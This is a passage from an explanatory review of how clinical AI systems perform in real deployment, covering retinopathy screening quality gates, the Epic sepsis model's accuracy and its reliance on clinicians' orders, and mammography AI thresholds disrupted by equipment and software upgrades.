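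The algorithm correctly labelled 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease (moderate retinopathy or worse). Health workers should also refer patients to hospital if their images are ungradable, so a fairer measure counts both reasons for referral. By that measure, the algorithm flagged 72.1% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit and wrongly cleared the other 27.9%. Sites differed widely, and at some, more than 30% of images were ungradable.

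Nunez do Rio and colleagues call this a worst case because the human graders saw every image of an eye and the algorithm saw only one view. The graders also disagreed with each other fairly often.

One response is to rebuild the software for the cheaper camera. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a successor to IDx-DR on a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with lower contrast and a smaller field of view. Among 626 people at eight primary care sites, 95.8% got a result. Sensitivity was 81.5%, compared with 87.2% for the tabletop version.

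This trial also helps to separate two explanations for poor performance, a brittle model and bad working conditions. Experts at a leading reading centre graded the same handheld pictures and found 67.2% of the diseased eyes, while the software found 79.6%. Since the experts did worse than the software, much of the problem is probably in the pictures, and retraining the software cannot make it reliably detect disease that is outside the frame.

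When Abràmoff's team instead scored the software against the experts' reading of those handheld-camera pictures, its sensitivity rose to 97.3%. Graders in the Australian and Indian studies read the clinic's own photographs, so they too would have missed any disease the camera did not capture.

A less accurate system may still find more disease if more clinics can afford it. The handheld version would find more if it reached at least 7% more patients (87.2 / 81.5 = 1.07), assuming both versions get a result equally often.

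### Strict and lax quality gates

A quality gate is the part of a system that decides whether an image is good enough to grade. If its threshold is too strict, it turns away patients whose images an expert could have read, which is mostly what happened in the Thai clinics. If the threshold is too lax, the model grades images that no expert would trust, as happened in two later studies.

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, compared three commercial systems on 250 patients in northern India and then installed the best one at a community health centre in Punjab. They introduced many of the controls that were missing in Thailand. Optometrists had 15 days of training, workers sealed the windows of the examination room, and patients sat in the dark for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen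 naturally. Human graders still judged the images of 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, including 21 eyes with cataracts. The software rejected only four of those 50 and gave results for the other 46.

The Punjab paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for detecting any retinopathy, but the two figures appear to be swapped. The software flagged 124 eyes and the graders found retinopathy in 189, so the software can't have detected more than 66% of the affected eyes. The reported sensitivity for referable disease was 78.9%.

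Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, found an even laxer image-quality check at ten general practices in Denmark. The software could return a grey result for a poor image but never did, although two quality controllers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Sensitivity was 73.7% (14 of 19 diseased eyes) with every available image included and 80.0% (12 of 15) without the ungradable ones. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

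Practice staff were supposed to check the images themselves and retake bad ones. They probably assumed that an image was good enough if the software didn't flag it, though the study did not test this. A quality check that never rejects an image may be worse than no check if it leads staff to stop looking for bad images themselves.

### The effective detection rate

To compare gates, one can work out what share of all diseased patients a service finds, including those whose pictures the software rejects. Call the share of patients with unusable pictures u, the software's sensitivity on the remaining pictures s, and the share of rejected patients who reach a specialist r. If the specialist misses nothing, then:

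effective detection rate = (1 − u) × s + u × r

In the Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured a sensitivity of 91.4% for vision-threatening disease in Thailand. If 21% of patients have unusable images, the software flags 91.4% of cases among the rest, and half of the rejected patients reach a specialist, the service would find about 83% of people with the disease. Of 1,000 such people, 790 would have usable images, and the software would flag 722 of them. Of the other 210, 105 would see a specialist, bringing the total found to 827.

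| Rejected patients who reach a specialist | Detection with 21% rejected | Detection with 4% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | 93% | 92% |

The 4% column corresponds roughly to the IDx-DR trial. At that rate, the software rejects so few people that it hardly matters how many of them travel. The 14% comes from Punjab, where Duggal and colleagues could confirm that nine of 64 referred patients had gone for an eye examination, five of them to places without eye care. Eleven patients gave the harvest as their reason for not going. The true attendance may be higher, because the team reached only 28 of the 64 by phone. These patients had also been referred for disease, not for unusable images.

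The calculation assumes that disease is equally common among people with usable and unusable pictures. The evidence on this is mixed. In the IDx-DR trial, 30% of people without a result had the disease, compared with 24% of the others. Using those rates lowers the 83% to 81%. In Denmark, disease was about as common in eyes with ungradable images (4 of 62) as in those with gradable ones (15 of 274). *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first pictures were ungradable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and 28% were still ungradable, so the true share could be between 10% and 38%.

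The formula also counts patients as found once the software flags the disease, even if they are never treated. It assumes the 91.4% sensitivity applies only to usable images. If that figure already counts patients referred because of unusable images as detected, the estimate needs changing.

Suppose the software grades the bad pictures instead of rejecting them, and finds a share q of the disease in them. By the same formula, rejection finds more disease only when r, the share of rejected patients who reach a specialist, is larger than q. In Denmark the software detected two of the four diseased eyes with ungradable pictures, so q was about 50%, although four eyes are far too few to rely on. If only 14% of rejected patients would reach a specialist, a strict image-quality gate could well miss more disease than a lax one.

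There is a good argument against having the software grade every poor image. A patient who gets a false all-clear may not come back for a year and may ignore symptoms in the meantime, whereas one whose image is rejected at least knows that the test failed. Grading poor images also produces more false alarms. It is usually better to reduce the number of poor images, or to have a specialist review the rejected ones remotely, as Beede's team did.

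### How the Thai system reached 94.7% accuracy

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues studied the deep-learning system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, its accuracy for vision-threatening disease was 94.7%. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who read the same images, and both had a specificity of about 95%.

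This is strong evidence that the model could grade ordinary Thai patients accurately. It is also compatible with what Beede's team saw, because software can be right about most of the patients it grades and still be a nuisance in a clinic where it often gives no grade. Beede's fieldwork ran alongside a study of the system's performance, very probably this one, so the famous failure and the good accuracy figures seem to come from the same project.

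The study kept some controls on who took part, excluding people with earlier treatment for retinopathy, people with other eye diseases that needed referral, and anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph. These exclusions probably matter little, since 96.3% of the patients considered for the study were eligible. A retina specialist also read every image as a safety measure, which was a bigger control. If Thailand met its target of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, its 200 retinal specialists would each have to read the images of about 13,500 patients to provide the same check. The AI was meant to take over this work.

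The study did not control image quality to the same degree. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of images. If these figures are for the best and worst sites, and half of the patients with rejected images reach a specialist, the effective detection rate would be about 88% at the best site and 75% at the worst, even though both use the same model and it is equally accurate on usable images.

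The system and its rules also referred 31.5% of patients, for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. At the national target, that rate would produce about 850,000 referrals a year for 1,500 ophthalmologists. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, object that the study did not prove the benefits of instant results, such as more patients following up a referral, and that specialist care may not be available for those who do. They also doubt that the results would hold if the programme's existing graders, who are not retina specialists, did the checking.

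England's programme comes closer to making research controls a permanent part of routine care. It screens more than two million people a year, dilates their pupils, takes two pictures of each eye and has trained graders read them under a quality assurance system. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* tests eight commercial systems on some 200,000 routine screening visits in North East London. Sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, according to Retinal Physician, so good routine photographs can support high accuracy at scale. But the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy visits, and only eight of the 25 systems invited took part.

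## Hospital prediction models from 2017: changing records and changing care

A hospital prediction model uses the electronic health record, which staff fill in to treat patients and send bills, whereas a retinal screening system uses a photograph taken for screening. The model combines vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and diagnoses into a risk score, and recalculates it throughout the patient's stay. Its accuracy depends on the habits of everyone who adds to the record, rather than on those of a camera operator who can be trained.

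The best-known of these models predicts sepsis. In *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, Halamka and Cerrato (2022) report more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or leaving for a hospice. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. More than half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model is a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and turns the total into a score, here from 0 to 100.

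### Orders, timing and codes

A laboratory result appears in the record only if someone ordered the test. Doctors often order a lactate test, for example, because they suspect that a patient has sepsis, so the order is informative before the result comes back. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital adds lactate to the standard tests for every new patient, the order no longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis, and risk scores may rise for patients who are no sicker than before.

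Diagnosis codes change too. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, according to a study of insurance claims cited in the supplement. Money also affects coding. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among these patients fell. Hospitals had probably started to give the label to milder cases.

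The clearest example of a change in record systems comes from intensive care. Researchers had trained a model that used laboratory tests and vital signs to predict deaths. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the unit replaced its CareVue software with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. Once the researchers changed how they prepared the data, the model worked with both products, which suggests that the drop came from the records rather than from changes in the patients or their care.

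In a retrospective study, the records for training and testing usually come from the same period, so the model is tested under the same ordering habits, software and codes it was trained on. Stored records can also hide delays, because a result that reached the ward hours after the blood sample was taken may look as if it was available immediately.

### The Michigan validation

The best-known outside test of the Epic model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

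With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). These included 843 with sepsis, so the sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases. An alert might have helped those 183, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

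The gap between the two AUCs reflects different definitions of sepsis as well as the move to a new hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not very useful to hospitals, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

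Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning hospitals do before going live, and had picked a low threshold suited to a team that wants to check many patients. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

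The argument about the threshold is weak, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and a higher one would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. Michigan's own operations committee had also chosen a threshold of 6 for live alerts, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The 183 patients are a better argument, but only for a hospital that can check 38 people for each of them.

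### Alerts that follow the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders raise the model's score for the patient, an alert appears at 12:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. The alert would count as 30 minutes early, even though the doctor had ordered treatment before it appeared.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from cases like this. They scored the model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

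| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random. The middle row is the usual way to test such a model, but it is less strict than it looks because in 85% of sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

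The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 may also be due to having less data early in a stay. The median number of orders in the record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model without orders, using only information such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. On this rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's fall comes from predicting earlier with less data, and the rest plausibly comes from losing the clues that clinicians leave. Either way, the model gave Michigan no useful warning before staff suspected sepsis.

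Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain why ordinary checks miss this problem. Developers routinely look for data leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. A doctor's order passes this check because it is in the record when the model runs. But there won't be an order for the patient nobody is worried about, who is the patient the hospital most wants to find. Testing at another hospital doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either, because doctors there also order cultures when they suspect sepsis.

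Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity performed almost as well as published models that used the full record. A model that relies on such clues to rank patients after doctors have begun their tests could still help decide who needs intensive care first. But it needs testing for that use, and a hospital shouldn't buy it as an early-warning system.

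Yang and colleagues propose a stricter test for models said to detect a change before clinicians do. Reviewers would see only what was in the record at a given hour, such as 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery, and judge whether the patient was already departing from a normal recovery. Evaluators would then check whether the model's signal came before the first sign that staff had noticed the change. The proposal is sensible but expensive, and the paper supports it with formal arguments, not a trial on patients.

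Epic responded to the 2024 analysis by saying that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and had published good results for patients (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). Some evidence supports this. One hospital study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alerts began, but it compared two periods and identified sepsis from billing codes, so recording more mild cases could have produced much of the improvement. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner.

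### What COVID-19 did to the alerts

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural experiment because hospitals' patients changed within weeks while the model's formula stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. It compared a single week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with a single week three weeks after. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

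Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the 6,634 remaining patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients arriving, or from the model flagging COVID-19 as sepsis.

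In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes the alerts as spurious. One of its authors chaired the committee that made the decision. Finlayson and colleagues write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, and it occurred alongside a change in the mix of patients.

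It is less clear whether the model's accuracy fell. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure it. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been about people in danger. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients by risk about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, a higher alert threshold might have reduced the alerts to a manageable number.

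Switching the model off still looks like a reasonable decision. The hospital's response to a sepsis alert was designed for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do nothing against a virus. About seven in eight of the model's alerts had been wrong before the pandemic, so the hospital gave up little. The warning came from overworked nurses, which is less reassuring. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report such problems, set up a committee with the power to act on the reports, and have their technical staff flag any change to software that supplies data to a model.

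### How fast do models decay?

COVID-19 was an extreme case, and the evidence on whether models decay in ordinary years is mixed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several long studies. One used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland between 2016 and 2018 to follow four models that predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training, and then their performance declined gradually. By contrast, a study of five models for the risks of heart surgery in the UK, with data from 2012 to 2019, found strong evidence of decline as patients' characteristics and the importance of different risk factors changed.

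A third study followed seven models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, for nine years. The models continued to rank patients well but lost calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 100 patients risks of about 20% and only ten of them have a kidney injury, it is badly calibrated even if those ten have the highest scores. A hospital that sends a specialist to everyone above 15% would then send them to many patients who don't need one.

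These results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different outcomes and measures. Staff record deaths in much the same way everywhere and in every year, while recorded sepsis depends on definitions, codes and clinicians' orders. The choice of measure also affects the conclusion, since the kidney models would have looked stable if the study had reported only AUC.

A more recent result is consistent with the Maryland one. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Epic model on records from January to May 2023. They ran it in silent mode at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system, from March to August 2024. They found no decline in performance over the study period, although by its end even the newest training records were 15 months old.

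Retraining every year would probably have kept the Maryland models working well, but it would have done little for the intensive care model in the months after the software changed. Hospitals therefore need both a retraining schedule to address gradual decline and a way to detect sudden failures, such as statistical tests on incoming data. Nobody has a good estimate of how often either problem occurs in models in use, partly because a hospital that sees nothing wrong has little reason to publish.

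### The redesigned sepsis model

Epic began work on version 2 of its sepsis model in February 2021 and released it in 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and each health system can train it on data from its own past patients.

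Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
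| AUC before clinicians' first sepsis-related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded because an early blood count was missing | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row is the most encouraging, because limiting the test to predictions made before clinicians acted lowered version 2's AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The original version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than version 2 at every site. Its AUC at Michigan in 2024–25 was therefore at least 0.65, no lower than the 0.63 measured there six years earlier, though the definition of sepsis had changed. So the original version seems to have been poor there from the start and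 not to have decayed.

Checking thresholds locally matters a lot. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have shown the problem.

The last row of the table concerns patients for whom the model had no reliable score in time, a problem similar to ungradable photographs. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. The lower figure overstates the harm, because the definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians had probably started to act on many of these cases. But the speed of the hospital's laboratory still limits how many patients the model can cover.

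Part of the rise in AUC comes from the choice of patients. Both 2026 studies included people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. These visits made up 68% of the total at Mass General Brigham, where the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 0.75 is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.63 from the 2021 study of hospitalised patients.

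Dutta and colleagues also scored the model against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 with the consensus definition and 0.85 with the CDC's. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, a model trained under one definition can fail when it moves to a hospital that uses another. Having several definitions also makes it easy for a vendor to choose a flattering figure or a critic a damning one.

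Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis. This holds for their blood culture and antibiotic results under the consensus definition, but the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Lactate was the first order in almost half of the sepsis cases in Kamran's study, so the new model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions.

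The consensus definition also misses patients with sepsis who were never treated, because it counts only those who eventually got cultures and antibiotics. An alert for one of these untreated patients counts as a false alarm. The definition may set the onset too late as well. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the consensus onset. At Mass General Brigham, with a threshold of 9, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. Clinicians reading a case at leisure may well recommend treatment sooner than those on a busy ward, but a 3.4-hour warning is less impressive if a good doctor would already have started antibiotics.

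At that threshold the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, but false alarms were still common, with about nine patients to check for each case found. At Michigan, the original model required about eight checks per case found but caught only a third of cases, so hospitals seem to get many more correct alerts with a similar number of false alarms per case. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differ.

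The improvement seems to support the view that the old model was brittle and needed data from the hospitals that used it, but the studies can't confirm this, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and none of the four health systems tested version 2 without local training. Local training also fits the model to local practice, so a hospital that changes its standard orders or record software may have to retrain it. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

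## Software and equipment upgrades in breast screening

A hospital that replaces its record software usually changes other things too, so it can be hard to tell what made a prediction model worse. In a breast screening programme in Aberdeen, the software on the X-ray machines changed while the AI stayed the same, which makes it much easier to identify the cause.

For *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 stored mammograms from the programme, taken from April 2016 to March 2019. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had preset the recall threshold at 0.1117. The programme used five Hologic X-ray machines of the same model, and the researchers knew of no differences between them when the study began.

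Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with 5.0% for the programme's radiologists. Kheiron had calibrated Mia for several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the model used here.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the programme's examinations, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the machines, on different dates. The image file headers, which list the machine's settings, showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was 8.3% to 13.2% on version 1.7 and 23.8% to 38.6% on version 1.8.

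The staggered dates make this strong evidence that the upgrade was responsible. One machine got the upgrade in about September 2016, two in early 2019 and one in May 2019, while the fifth, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. Mia can't have been the cause either, because the researchers used only one version of it.

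The upgrade did not make the human readers less accurate. For the first radiologist to read each mammogram, sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 87.9% and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. A programme that monitored only its radiologists' results would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### How ranking survives when a threshold fails

A recall threshold sits in the upper tail of healthy women's scores, where a small shift in scores moves many women across it. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 11% of healthy women is 1.23 standard deviations above their average. If an upgrade then raises all of these scores by 0.7 standard deviations, the same threshold flags about 30%. But if the scores of women with cancer rise by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, as in the invented X-ray study.

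The Aberdeen results are consistent with this, but the AUC of 0.95 covers images from both software versions together, so it is only indirect evidence about each. The results after Kheiron set a separate threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it, are better evidence. The table shows these results for 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set the thresholds.

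| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, one threshold per software version | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
| Cancers flagged, out of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

The new thresholds missed 21 more cancers and spared about 16,000 healthy women a recall, or roughly 760 women for each additional cancer missed. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, those that appear between screening rounds. Radiologists might have caught some of these earlier with its help, but experts who reviewed the original mammograms could see nothing in at least 17 of the 47 cases.

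A recall rate of 13% is still well above the UK's limit of 9%, which applies after two readers have settled their disagreements. Much of the excess arises because Kheiron set the thresholds where sensitivity and specificity were as nearly equal as possible. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so a specificity of about 88% means recalling about 12% of all the women. A higher threshold would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers.

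It is unclear from this case whether the failure was due to the model or to the conditions it was used in. Mia did not handle the new images well, though radiologists did, which suggests that the model was brittle. But two new numbers restored most of its usefulness without retraining.

### A threshold from 2016 in London clinics

Google had similar trouble when it moved its mammography system from stored images to live ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the system on mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It flagged 54% of the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Its recall rate was only slightly higher than the reader's (6.5% compared with 5.5%).

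Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the system in silent mode at 12 sites in two London services, with a threshold for each service that the team had set using the older data. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the stored images.

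The team then raised the thresholds. It wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first readers' rate, and the AI to send fewer than 2.5 times as many cases to arbitration, where further readers settle disagreements. At the first service the AI's recall rate fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for first readers, which just met the recall target. About a sixth of the narrowing in the gap came from the first readers there recalling more women than before. At the second service the AI still recalled 10.0% of women, against 4.7% for first readers, so one adjustment was not enough there.

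Equipment was part of the cause. In the stored images, the AI had recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions, which Aberdeen used. On the bell-curve assumption, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations would produce that difference. The older model produced 77,840 of the mammograms and the newer one only 4,692, so the overall recall rate barely showed the problem.

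Kelly and colleagues found that human readers had also changed, recalling patients less often since 2016, especially at the second service. This complicates using the first reader as a benchmark, because an AI that tracks radiologists' recall rates will also follow any change in their habits.

### Machines from three manufacturers

Both of these failures produced too many recalls, which staff would notice quickly. If new equipment lowers the scores instead, the system misses cancers and staff just see fewer recalls.

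Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from the screening programme of the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The mammograms came from machines by three manufacturers, and the system scored each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then did the same for each machine separately.

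| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Share flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Share flagged at its own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at its own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With the common threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, but only 4 of the 82 they had found on images from other machines. It also flagged the fewest women on the Philips machines, so anyone judging it by the workload it created would have thought it worked best there.

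Separate thresholds cut the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and slightly raised the number of cancers found. Performance on the Philips images remained poor, possibly because the maker had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Its licence nevertheless covered all mammography machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that a programme may have to stop using the AI on some machines.

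The Philips result is uncertain because it is based on 35 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% runs from about 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to make the thresholds look better than they are. A threshold below 16 would have caught more of the Philips cancers but caused more false alarms. The radiologists had found 94% of the cancers on the same machines while wrongly recalling only 3% of healthy women, so the images were good enough.

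Upgrades can also change how a model ranks patients, which adjusting the threshold can't fully correct. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025), Cai, Golatta and colleagues tested three models that use ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness to identify breast cancer. With data from the scanner's updated software, the AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, but fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for the third. All three models were trained on the same patients, so a clinic couldn't have predicted whether its own model would improve or get worse.

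### New versions of the AI

The AI itself also changes, and its average performance usually improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a commercial system, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 the most suspicious. Of the 737 cancers found by screening, 642 received the top score from the older version and 689 from the newer one. The AUC for these cancers rose from 0.949 to 0.976, while the share of all examinations given the top score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

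The net gain of 47 cancers in the top group came from 58 moving in and 11 dropping out. For three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the mammogram at least moderately suspicious. In the large Swedish randomised trial, which used the older version, two radiologists read examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that arrangement, the update would give a second reader to 58 women with cancer and remove the second reader for 11 others.

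Among 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score of 10 hardly changed after the update, from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had moved into that group and 24 had moved out. The update had therefore changed the result for almost a quarter of these women, which a programme that compared only the totals would miss. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which is about language models, uses the term "negative flips" for cases that get worse while the average improves.

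This is a reason to test updates rather than refuse them. The newer version is clearly better at ranking, and a programme that kept the old one to protect 11 women would fail 58 others. However, Larsen and colleagues used images from one make of machine, so the balance might be different elsewhere. They also couldn't measure how the new scores would affect radiologists' decisions. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 31% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, compared with 25% for the older one, so the new scores could make some false alarms more persuasive.

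### Language models that a supplier can replace

A screening programme normally knows which version of its mammography software it has. A clinic that uses a language model hosted on the supplier's computers may not know which version it is using, because the supplier can replace the model, or change the hidden instructions that guide its answers, without changing the name.

Shi, Wu and colleagues in China (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, had GPT-4 read transcripts of follow-up calls from a trial of heart scans. It answered five questions about each call, such as whether the patient had died, gone into hospital or taken medicine. They gave it the same 321 calls from one hospital on three dates and compared its answers with those of trained staff.

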